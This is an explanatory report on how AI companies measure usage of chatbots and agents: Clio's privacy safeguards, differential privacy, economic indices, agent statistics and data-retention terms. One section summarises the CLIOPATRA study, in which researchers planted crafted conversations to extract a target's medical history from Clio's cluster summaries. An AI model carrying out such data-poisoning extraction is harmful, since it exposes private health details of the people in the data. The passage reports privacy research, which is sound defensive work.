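Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so the hotel agents' sessions might still be counted in a broader group called something like "manage pricing and stock". Nobody reading the summary would then know that hotels were involved.

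A minimum can also fail to hide a small number. If a cluster has 100 conversations, and the published figures are 70% low frustration and 29% medium, the remaining conversation must be high. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals a fact about an identifiable person or organisation.

Rare events pose the same difficulty as concentrated ones. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, however serious, and Anthropic switches the minimums off for its safety investigations. Outside testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise the minimums substantially for published research. That should make it harder to identify a tool or a customer, but more firms could then share an unusual practice without it appearing in the results.

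### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to the published figures. Its aim is that nobody can learn much about one record from the results, whatever else they know. Let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that differ by one record, and *M* the procedure that produces the published result. *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of results *E*,

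Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + *δ*.

If *δ* is zero and *ε* is 0.5, adding the baker's conversation to the data can make any given result at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy and requires more noise.

A common method for counts is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. Its scale is the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the count, divided by *ε*. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale. With *ε* = 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. That is 57% of a count of 5, 7% of a count of 40 and 0.07% of a count of 4,000.

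Agents complicate this because one customer can account for many records. The wholesaler with the invoice agent sent 9,000 requests in March, and noise that hides one request barely hides the wholesaler. If a provider protected whole accounts and let each contribute up to 9,000 requests to a count, the sensitivity would be 9,000 and the standard deviation of the noise, at the same *ε*, would be about 25,000 requests. That is tolerable in a total of 50 million but would obscure the count for a niche activity. The provider could count only the first 100 requests from each account, which would reduce the noise to about 280 requests but leave out most of what its largest customers do.

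Counting accounts is much easier because each account adds at most one to the number of firms whose agents have a payment tool, so the sensitivity is 1 again. Differential privacy is therefore far better suited to counting how many firms do something than to measuring how much of it they do, at least when a few firms do most of it.

OpenAI says it applies differential privacy to Signals, but the document that introduced Signals doesn't give a value for *ε* or specify whether the noise protects one message or everything a user wrote. Both strongly affect how much privacy the method provides. At *ε* = 10, for example, the factor of 1.65 becomes about 22,000.

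### A formally private version of Clio

Adding noise to a written description is much harder than adding it to a count, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for not offering a formal guarantee with Clio. *Urania*, a Google Research paper (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by never showing the conversations or their summaries to the model that writes the descriptions.

Urania finds clusters with a differentially private form of *k*-means, adds noise to their sizes, and skips those that then seem too small. For each conversation sampled from a remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The baker's conversation might contribute "invoice" and "letter", but no word outside the list. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and passes only the most frequent ones to another model, which writes the cluster's description.

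Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio on a public set of chats. With the weakest privacy setting, Urania's descriptions covered 72% of the topics the simplified Clio found. With the strongest setting, they covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The first step towards stronger privacy removed only about a tenth of the clusters but over a third of the topic coverage. The researchers suspect that the method was dropping certain kinds of conversation altogether, but they couldn't tell which.

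Even the strongest setting gives a fairly loose guarantee. By the paper's formula, its *ε* values add up to 4, plus 1 for building the keyword list, and e^4 is already about 55. For the weakest setting the sum is 16, and e^16 is nearly nine million. These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker might fall well short of them, but anyone who wants Urania for its guarantee would have to accept a large loss of detail.

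When a model compared the two sets of descriptions, it chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak support, because both sets averaged below 1.4 on a separate scale from 1 to 5. Urania also protects only one conversation at a time. The researchers leave protecting everything from one user as an open problem, which is the protection that matters for a firm whose agent runs thousands of sessions.

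### Attempts to extract private details

Anthropic published Clio's prompts, so outsiders can test parts of it on their own machines. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) uses the prompts to examine how well models notice personal names, an ability that Clio's first and last safeguards both depend on. *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests cluster summaries for leaks.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) present the most serious challenge so far. They built a local copy of Clio and gave it real public chats mixed with invented medical ones. They then simulated an attacker who knows a few facts about the target, adds specially written conversations to the data, and reads the published summaries. The attacker learned the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases and almost never drew a wrong conclusion. Automated privacy checks missed major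 leaks. The attack worked less often when the dataset was larger.

When the researchers reported the general risk to Anthropic, the company acknowledged it, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and listed mitigations it was exploring, such as better filtering. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic also commissioned an audit from Imperial College London. The audit team had two weeks to identify people from the clusters and could not identify anyone.

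Annamalai and colleagues reply, correctly, that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. The Imperial team started from finished clusters, so the audit tested what an outsider can learn from published data. It could not show what happens when someone adds conversations before the clusters are made.

Anthropic considers such planting possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. The attacker wouldn't know when a study was sampling or what it was meant to find out, and both the planted conversations and the target's would have to be randomly selected. If a study drew 250,000 conversations from 250 million (a made-up total), each would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included. This argument seems strong for a single study with a secret sampling window. It is weaker for Anthropic's economic reports, which now draw on every day's traffic and so leave no window to guess.

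The researchers also point out that outside partners, or people who know them, may learn a study's design in advance. They argue that only formal guarantees will be enough. One of the three, Peter Kairouz, works at Google and co-wrote *Urania*, so he has a stake in the alternative, though the experiment can be judged on its own merits.

### When Claude labels Claude's work

According to Anthropic, a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and the error is hard to catch because privacy protections prevent anyone from reading the conversations. In the pilot, the outside researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly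 suspected the wording was at fault.

Claude also tends to find whatever it is asked to look for. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of asking what each user thinks about running. Claude might infer that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because they seem to prefer sitting down. If asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will report a fault in every one unless "nothing" is an allowed answer. Clio's prompts make this worse by slightly favouring clusters that clearly describe harm, so ordinary help with a legal question can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice".

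Clio's accuracy figures don't measure how common these errors are, because Anthropic tested Clio on labels for conversation topics. Anthropic warns against citing the figures for the accuracy of judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. The same caution should apply to judgements about whether a person supervised an agent. Anthropic's study of tool calls found that Claude sometimes reports people who aren't there when it makes these judgements.

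Small error rates matter most for rare events. Suppose an agent pays a bill without approval in 100 of 10,000 sessions, and a classifier is right 98% of the time, both for these sessions and for the rest. It finds 98 of the 100 but also flags 198 of the other 9,900. The provider would report 296 sessions, about three times the true number. Errors like this could badly distort Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, because the percentage is so low.

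A provider that knew the error rates could correct the total. If the classifier catches a share *s* of real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

true share = (reported share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example this is (2.96% − 2%) / (98% − 2%), or 1%, the true rate. But someone has to check a sample of the same kind of traffic by hand to learn *s* and *f*, and privacy constraints ruled that out for the customer data in Anthropic's study of agents.

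When Claude grades its own work, it may also repeat its own mistakes. If Claude misreads an invoice and pays the wrong supplier, another copy of Claude may misread it the same way and record the task as a success. Checking Claude's labels against an outside measure helps. METR has Claude estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, and it compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The estimates correlated with the known times, which is some reassurance about that one kind of label.

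Changes to the labelling model can also distort trends. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep updating Clio to the latest versions of Claude to improve its safeguards. If a new version is better at detecting when a person has approved a payment, human oversight will appear to rise even if people approve payments no more often than before. The provider could check for this by running the new model on the old transcripts, if it still had them.

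## Economic indices built from usage records

Anthropic and OpenAI publish regular statistics on the work that people and firms bring to their models. Anthropic's series, the Anthropic Economic Index, starts with data from December 2024. OpenAI's series, Signals, has a companion series for business customers, Enterprise Signals. Outside economists already use some of this data. Anthropic notes, for example, that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen drew on the Index's distinction between automated and collaborative use to study changes in the labour market.

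Both companies began by measuring conversations between a person and a chatbot, but agents now produce much of the output. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the company's agent product Codex generated 64% of the text, measured in tokens, that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined in June 2026. Counting conversations or messages can badly misrepresent this kind of work.

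### From a transcript to a percentage

Suppose a programmer in Copenhagen pastes code into Claude.ai, says it adds value-added tax twice, and asks Claude to fix it. Claude sends back a corrected version. She replies that credit notes still come out wrong, and Claude fixes that too.

If a conversation about fixing a software bug is in Anthropic's random sample, Claude answers a fixed set of questions about it. Claude labels the task by choosing from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks workers do in each occupation. The closest match is modifying software to correct errors, which was the most common task on Claude.ai in November 2025, at 6% of conversations. Because O*NET links tasks to occupations, the conversation also counts towards the "Computer and Mathematical" group of jobs, which accounted for 34% of conversations.

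Claude also labels how the programmer worked with it. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, describe five modes:

- directive, where the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth;
- feedback loop, where the user hands over a task and gives feedback as needed;
- learning, where the user asks for information or an explanation;
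- task iteration, where the user and Claude work on something together over several rounds;
- validation, where the user asks for comments on their own work.

Directive conversations and feedback loops count as automation, and the other modes as augmentation. The Copenhagen conversation is a borderline case. The programmer handed over the repair and reported what was still wrong, which sounds like a feedback loop, but Claude could also classify the second round as task iteration, and the conversation would then count as augmentation.

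For geography, Anthropic calculates a usage index for each country:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population.

Denmark scored 2.1 in November 2025, meaning its residents used Claude about twice as much as its population would suggest. Anthropic also assigns each task a value, which is the average hourly wage of US workers who do it. Each transcript then adds one to several counts, and in a sample of a million conversations it changes each share by 0.0001 percentage points.

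The labels describe the work, not the person doing it. A baker who repaired her own website would be counted in the same occupational group as a programmer and assigned the same American wage. In a survey that Anthropic ran in 2026, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the difference to managers using Claude for tasks other than management.

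### Firms' software and finer labels

The September 2025 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index was the first to include API traffic, most of which comes from firms' software. Appel and colleagues classified 77% of it as automation, against about half of Claude.ai conversations. Programming was the most common use in both, but the API had more office and administrative work and less education and writing. Firms' most common tasks tended to cost more than rarer ones, so the researchers concluded that a model's abilities matter more to firms than its price.

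At that point, Anthropic published geographic figures only for Claude.ai. Agents are harder to assign to a country, since a Danish firm's agent might run on a server in Ireland and deal with customers in Brazil.

The same edition reported that automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai, accounting for 49% of conversations in August. Anthropic had by then replaced the model that labelled the conversations, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4. When Appel and colleagues reran the August data with the older model, automation came to 45%. The next edition used a third model, Sonnet 4.5, and reported that automation had fallen to 45% in November, with augmentation ahead again. That drop is the same size as the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 on the August data. Anthropic says that changing the labelling model tends to have modest effects, and directive conversations fell further,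 from 39% to 32%. Even so, the drop in automation is too small to support strong conclusions about how people's habits are changing.

That edition, published in January 2026, added five measures that Anthropic calls economic primitives: the complexity of the task, the skills of the user and Claude, the purpose (work, coursework or personal), Claude's autonomy, and whether the task succeeded. Autonomy differs from automation because someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French automates the whole job but leaves Claude little to decide.

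Anthropic checked the new labels on Claude.ai against a researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts that staff could read because the users had submitted feedback. It checked the API labels using internal and synthetic data. It claims only that the labels are directionally accurate, meaning that a task with a higher complexity score is probably more complex.

| November 2025 | Claude.ai | First-party API |
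|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 46% | 74% |
| Directive | 32% | 64% |
| Estimated time for a person without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Estimated time for a person with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Judged successful by Claude | 67% | 49% |

Some of these differences may come from how Anthropic divides the data. A Claude.ai record can contain a whole conversation, but an API record is a single prompt and its response, sometimes from the middle of a session. The labelling model may therefore miss back-and-forth and overestimate directive use. An API record also doesn't show whether a job that looked unfinished at step 12 was complete by step 30, which could lower the success rate. But the table would look the same if, as Anthropic suggests, the differences arise because people in longer conversations can clarify and correct course.

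Anthropic also estimated how quickly use of Claude was evening out across the United States. It assumed that a state's usage index moves towards 1 at a steady rate:

ln(index now) = *α* + *β* × ln(index three months earlier).

The simplest estimate of *β*, 0.77, implies that a state's distance from the average would halve in about eight months. Random sampling errors can make states appear to converge, because a state with an unusually high reading in one sample will probably have a lower one in the next. Anthropic tried to correct for this by using the mix of jobs in each state, which doesn't depend on the sample, and got a *β* of 0.89, which implies a halving time of about 18 months. It concluded that states would reach equal use in two to five years. The March 2026 edition, with one more data point, raised that estimate to five to nine years.

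### User experience, then outputs and opinions

In the March edition, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users used Claude more for work and less for personal questions. Their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points when comparing people within the same narrow task, and about 4 after adding controls for model, purpose and country. So easier tasks don't explain the whole gap. But people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude within six months, and Anthropic cannot observe them. The gap could therefore come from less successful users dropping out rather than from users learning.

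The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, partly because people were finding more varied uses for Claude. Personal use, for instance, rose from 35% to 42%, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, in part because students in some countries were on holiday. The share also fell because programming was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code had come to make up a large share of the sampled traffic. This move was part of the reason that the average wage attached to Claude.ai tasks fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. Chat figures alone can therefore make Claude's work seem to be losing value when some of the more valuable work has moved to an agent.

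Automation in API traffic "decreased sharply" over the same three months. Claude Code seems a plausible cause, though Anthropic doesn't attribute the drop to it. People often direct Claude Code step by step, while a firm's invoice software runs on its own. If so, the figure fell because the mix of products in the sample changed, and firms may have automated as much as before. Sales outreach and automated trading, two kinds of API use that look more like unattended agents, at least doubled their shares.

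Anthropic used daily samples for the June edition and found that recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. It also began sorting what each conversation produced into more than 30 categories. Of conversations in chat and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), 93% produced an identifiable output, most often an explanation (17%) or a document or report (15%). Conversations that produced an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median.

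The output labels allow comparisons of similar work across products. Claude's autonomy, rated on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of that gap arose because Claude Code users delegated more when producing the same kind of output, and the rest because they produced different kinds of output. Claude Code sessions also use Anthropic's most capable models much more often, but this doesn't explain the whole gap, which was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet.

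The difference is clearest for blog posts and articles. The median conversation that produced one in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

Usage records don't show what people expect from AI or how it affects them outside the session, so Anthropic also surveyed users and linked their answers to their activity. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 respondents. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work in a year's time. People who used Claude in more automated ways were more optimistic about pay and job security. Anthropic can't entirely rule out that people already enthusiastic about AI delegate more, but the result barely changed when it controlled for how long people had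 been using Claude.

Respondents also said AI could do more of their work than the Index had recorded Claude doing in their occupations. Among other explanations, Anthropic says that few people do every task listed for their occupation and that the survey reached heavier users.

In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard for the Index still gave 26 June as its last update, and there was no sign of a newer edition. Anthropic has instead published separate studies of particular groups. One of these, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the company's employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

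### Signals and Enterprise Signals

OpenAI's public statistics on individuals count messages. The October 2026 update of OpenAI's *Signals individual data* uses a sample of messages sent from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. It still excludes enterprise accounts, and it also excludes Codex. As an alternative to chat topics, OpenAI offers downloadable monthly shares by O*NET work activity, a broader category than the individual tasks that Anthropic uses.

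Most of the figures are shares within a month. OpenAI's documentation writes one as P(topic | month), the share of that month's messages that fall under each topic. If writing made up 30% of messages in two successive months, the number of writing messages might still have doubled if total messages doubled too. A shrinking share of programming messages could mean that programmers had moved to Codex, which the dataset excludes.

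Enterprise Signals ranks business customers each month by output tokens (the tokens a model generates) per active user. OpenAI calls the top tenth "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms". In January 2026, frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, and by June they generated 8.3 times as many.

Frontier firms are bound to come out ahead, because OpenAI selects them by the same measure it then compares. The growth of the gap is more informative, but it doesn't show that these firms are getting more done. A firm that moved its existing work from ChatGPT to Codex would probably rise in the ranking, because agents tend to use more tokens. OpenAI warns that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value and treats them as a rough indication of how much work employees ask AI to take on.

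Between February and the August report, the number of weekly Codex users in enterprise legal departments grew 108-fold, compared with fivefold in engineering. OpenAI gives these multiples without the underlying numbers, so they don't show which department added more users. A rise from 10 lawyers to 1,080, for example, would be faster growth than a rise from 100,000 engineers to 500,000, but it would add far fewer people.

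Enterprise Signals also reports on a sample of more than 10 million messages. Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT, while programming and "system or agent operations" together made up nearly 75% of messages to agents. System or agent operations accounted for 32% of agentic messages in recruiting and 26% in sales. Each week, 21% of active users at frontier firms used plugins, which connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms.

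### Codex in three groups of users

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public figures on how people use OpenAI's agents. The researchers, all OpenAI employees or contractors, compare people with personal accounts, people with business or enterprise accounts, and OpenAI's own staff.

Sample sizes varied by question. The figures for growth by type of user come from a 3% sample, and those for the mix of tasks among outside users come from a 4% sample. Estimates of task length come from 0.1% of individual accounts, all belonging to people who let OpenAI train models on their data.

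| June 2026 | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Most users outside OpenAI still ran one agent at a time, but 28.6% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more at once at some point in a single week. Johnston and colleagues present the staff's usage as a preview of what use may look like when there are few barriers. They acknowledge that OpenAI is not a typical workplace, since its employees can use as much AI as they like and have colleagues who build it.

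The choice of average greatly affects these results. The average engineer in an outside organisation generated 26.8% of their output tokens with Codex, but engineers as a group generated 88.3% of theirs that way. For example, if nine engineers each generate 1,000 tokens in ChatGPT and a tenth generates 72,000 in Codex, Codex's share is 10% for the average engineer and 89% for the group. The first figure better shows whether engineers have changed how they work, and the second better shows how much of the output comes from agents.

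Tasks also seem to be getting longer. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The share who made at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

But these shares can rise even if requests don't get longer, because people who make more requests have more chances to make a long one. If 1% of requests were eight-hour tasks, and their lengths were independent, someone who made 10 requests in a month would have about a 10% chance of making at least one that long. With 50 requests, the chance would be about 39%. This effect is probably too small to explain the whole rise from 2.1% to 25.6%, but the share of requests that were long would be a cleaner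 measure of the change.

The researchers also measured how long agents run. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, roughly the same as three agents working around the clock. These totals include pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses. They exclude jobs that run without interaction, such as those started by a batch script, and so leave out some of the most independent agents.

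### One repair, six records

Suppose the programmer in Copenhagen gives the tax bug to Claude Code instead of pasting the code into a chat. Claude Code finds the faulty function, reads the file, edits it, writes a test, runs the test and drafts a note to her colleagues. This might take six requests to the model. Anthropic says that when Claude Code splits its work into smaller calls like these, they are labelled as separate tasks in the Index's API data.

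When an agent makes several requests for one job and each is labelled separately, the statistics can change even if the work stays the same. Suppose a provider handles 100 jobs a day with one request each, of which 30 are bug repairs and 70 are unrelated to programming. An agent then takes over the repairs and makes six requests for each. The labelling model classifies two of the six as correcting errors and four as other programming tasks.

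| | One request per job | Agent makes six requests per repair |
|---|---|---|
| Total requests | 100 | 250 |
| Programming | 30 (30%) | 180 (72%) |
| Correcting errors | 30 (30%) | 60 (24%) |

The agent fixed the same 30 bugs, but programming's share has more than doubled and its most common task now appears less dominant. Something similar may have happened in the Index. Programming grew as a share of API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026, but the share of the ten most common tasks barely changed, from 32% to 33%. Anthropic attributes this to how Claude Code splits up its work.

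Johnston and colleagues avoid much of this problem by labelling each request by the outcome the user wanted, rather than by the tools Codex used. A bug repair then counts once, whether it takes two steps or 200. This is easier in the provider's own product, where it can tell which messages came from a person. In an agent built by a customer, the original instruction may have come from another program.

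Counting messages from people errs in the opposite direction. If people write 100 blog posts in chat at 13 prompts each, the provider records 1,300 prompts. If half of the posts move to an agent that needs one prompt each, the total falls to 700. Measured this way, use of AI would drop by almost half, even though people still produced 100 posts with it and left more of the decisions to the model.

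Business data also suggest that message counts are a limited measure of AI use. In the first edition of what became Enterprise Signals, OpenAI found that message volume explained only 36% of the gap between frontier and typical firms. Johnston and colleagues accordingly expect active users, chats and message volume to become less informative as agents spread. They suggest tracking the complexity of delegated tasks, running time, workflow reuse, how many agents run at once and what the agents produce.

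Each of these measures also has problems. Token counts rise when a model becomes wordier, and running time falls when it becomes faster. An hour of an agent's time also isn't equivalent to an hour of an employee's, so Anthropic's six-to-one ratio doesn't measure how much of the company's work agents do.

O*NET is also limited because it lists what people do at work. Some of what agents do, such as instructing a sub-agent or shortening a long conversation to fit into a request, has no obvious equivalent in an occupation. Johnston and colleagues wrote their own list of task categories for Codex, which suits agents better but is harder to compare with occupational statistics. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as AI systems interact more with each other, perhaps in ways that simple classifiers can't interpret.

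Researchers still choose different units for similar questions. Two studies of scientists appeared a day apart in November 2026. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions, while *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists. Nobody can tell from these totals which group used AI more, because a session can contain one message or a hundred. Liao and colleagues also found that after about a third of requests, scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output. If scientists switched to an agent that checked its own work, that share might fall, even if the work received just as much checking.

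### Chat figures and agent figures

| Published figures | What they count | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, Claude.ai shares to March 2026 | Conversations | Mostly chat |
| Economic Index, "Claude conversations", June 2026 | Conversations | Chat and Cowork combined |
| Economic Index, comparisons with Claude Code, June 2026 | Sessions | An agent product |
| Economic Index, API shares | Single prompts with their responses | A mixture of agents and simpler software |
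| Signals, individual accounts | Messages | Mostly chat |
| Enterprise Signals | Tokens, users and messages | ChatGPT and Codex, separately for some measures |
| Codex shares, task lengths and running times | Tokens, requests and users | An agent product |

Chat and agent products overlap. Johnston and colleagues report that in the week before 11 June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool, while almost 40% of Codex turns used none. Some of what Signals counts is also agent activity by Anthropic's broad definition of an agent.

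The June edition of the Index has a similar problem because it combines chat with Cowork. If Cowork users began handing over whole reports while chat users kept asking questions, the average for "Claude conversations" would show a mild rise in autonomy, even though neither group had changed by that amount.

Agents that firms build for themselves are the hardest to find in any of these series. OpenAI's Signals data for individuals leave out business accounts, and the Codex study covers OpenAI's own products. Enterprise Signals ranks eight industries by how intensively they use the API, with professional, scientific and technical services first, but the ranking does not show what the firms' software does.

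Anthropic's API figures come closer, since they include tasks such as writing sales emails (0.47% of traffic in November 2025) and scheduling meetings (0.16%). But the Index sorts API records by task and mode of use, not by whether the model had tools, so it doesn't separate a program that asks Claude to put an email into one of five folders from an agent that reads the email, answers it and issues a refund. The wholesaler's invoice agent could contribute up to three records for one bill, probably under office and administrative work.

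## What zero data retention and enterprise terms take out of view

Agents that firms build for themselves are hard to find in the published figures, partly because of contracts. Suppose the wholesaler with the invoice agent asks Anthropic for zero data retention (ZDR), and Anthropic agrees. Under this contract term, a provider doesn't store content after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company then keeps no prompts or responses "at rest" (in lasting storage) after the API returns its response.

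Under zero data retention, the supplier's email still passes through Anthropic's computers with each request, but Anthropic then discards it, along with the ledger line and the payment order. The term covers only prompts and responses, so Anthropic can keep the metadata. Anthropic can use the metadata to bill the wholesaler, but not to find out in June whether the wholesaler's agent had a payment tool in March.

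OpenAI and Anthropic each require customers to get approval before using ZDR. Anthropic enables it one organisation at a time, while OpenAI lets approved customers choose it for individual projects, so a firm may have one agent under ZDR and another on ordinary terms. Anthropic warns that ZDR doesn't cover a programmer who signs in to Claude Code with a personal account instead of the employer's.

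### Terms that people confuse with ZDR

Promises not to train models on customers' data are much more common than ZDR, but they limit what a provider can learn far less. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* rules out training without the customer's permission or instruction. Neither promise requires the company to delete data sooner. A provider could keep every prompt for a year and publish statistics about the prompts without training a model on them.

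Providers usually delete business traffic after 30 days by default. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless it needs them longer to enforce its usage policy, the law requires it to keep them, or the customer has agreed to different terms. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. A month gives a provider enough time to sample the traffic, have a model label the sample and save the counts.

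Google Cloud says it may log a customer's prompts when its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and that it keeps those logs for up to 90 days. Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. If large firms are more likely to sign these agreements, Google may have less stored content from its largest customers than from its small ones.

OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which, like ZDR, keeps customer content out of the abuse logs, with rare exceptions for images and files. But customers can still use features that store their data. For example, OpenAI's Responses interface keeps a conversation for at least 30 days by default so that the customer can retrieve it. ZDR turns that storage off, even if the customer's software requests it. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI can therefore hold an agent's full conversations even though their content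 is missing from the abuse logs.

Under the US health privacy law HIPAA, hospitals and insurers need a business associate agreement with a provider before it may handle patients' records. Anthropic offers this agreement as an alternative to ZDR. The agreement requires safeguards such as encryption, access controls and audit logs, but not immediate deletion, so a hospital's agent might leave a complete record of its activity with the provider.

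Stored content encrypted under a customer's own key is still retained, although the customer can make it unreadable by withdrawing the key. The provider also needs a readable copy whenever the model works on the content. Google doesn't apply customers' keys to its abuse logs or to the cache that some Gemini models write to disk.

An enterprise contract can even lengthen retention. Some companies have to audit how their employees use AI, which they can do through Anthropic's Compliance API. The API's transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions on employees' own machines are kept for six years by default.

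### What providers keep under ZDR

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them. If its classifier detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even under zero data retention.

If Anthropic's safety systems flag a session, it can also store the inputs and outputs for up to two years, with or without ZDR. Its standard terms for business customers allow it to keep the classifier scores for flagged chats for up to seven years. These records would be a very poor sample of what agents do. If a fraud classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the wholesaler's 9,000 requests in March, the only content Anthropic stored from the agent would be nine honest payments that looked like fraud.

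Many features need to store something in order to work, and the provider keeps that data even if the customer has ZDR for everything else. Several of them are features that people use to build or run agents:

- Anthropic's batch service, which processes large jobs in the background, keeps data for 29 days.
- Its hosted sandbox for running code keeps data for up to 30 days.
- Claude Managed Agents, where Anthropic runs the agent's program as well as the model, keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them, unless the customer hosts the agents itself.
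- OpenAI's interfaces for hosted agents and saved conversations also keep data until the customer deletes it.
- Google's Deep Research agent stores prompts and session data for seven days, and customers can't turn this off, though they can delete a session early.

Tools that run on the customer's own machines are compatible with ZDR. An invoice agent that the wholesaler runs itself could therefore leave Anthropic with almost no record of its activity, while the same agent on Anthropic's hosted service would leave full transcripts. If customers move their agents to hosted services for convenience, providers will have more data to study even if their privacy terms stay the same.

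Some customers may give up part of their ZDR protection without noticing. When a customer with ZDR uses a feature that ZDR doesn't cover, Anthropic's API generally accepts the request and the feature's own retention rules apply, whereas for customers with a health-data agreement, it rejects most requests that use a feature ineligible under that agreement. Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool run code to filter their results, which by default takes them outside ZDR. If the wholesaler's engineers upgraded the tool without changing that setting, Anthropic could start keeping data it previously discarded.

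Google customers get ZDR by completing a checklist rather than signing a single contract. They have to avoid grounding with Google Search, which adds search results to the model's answers and stores queries for three days, and grounding with Google Maps, which stores prompts and outputs for 30 days. They also have to turn off the saving of conversations in one of Google's interfaces, where it is on by default. Customers whose policies forbid any storage on disk also have to turn off the disk cache, which holds data computed from their inputs for up to 24 hours.

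Caches can also help link requests into sessions. To avoid repeating work, Anthropic holds hashes of recent prompts in memory until the cache expires, including for ZDR customers. Wang and colleagues used hashes of this kind to reconstruct sessions at Alibaba. Anthropic could probably link the invoice agent's three requests the same way while the hashes last. But it has committed to retaining only what a feature technically requires, and caching doesn't require a lasting record of sessions.

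Usage metrics are another exception to ZDR. If a company turns on metrics logging in Claude Code to track its programmers' productivity, Anthropic may keep those statistics. When an agent sends data to a website or an outside company's tool, the provider learns nothing extra, but the recipient's policies apply and it may keep the data.

### The New York Times order

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI in that case to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted.

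The order affected ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with API customers who didn't have ZDR. OpenAI told customers that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API traffic under ZDR. After 26 September 2025, OpenAI generally no longer had to save new logs, but it still had to keep those it had already saved.

OpenAI kept the preserved logs in a separate system and limited access to a small legal and security team, so researchers got no better view of how people used AI. But the episode showed a practical advantage of ZDR over a deletion schedule, because OpenAI had no logs to preserve for ZDR customers. The judge would have had to order the company to start keeping logs, a much larger demand than telling it to stop deleting them.

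### Records on cloud platforms

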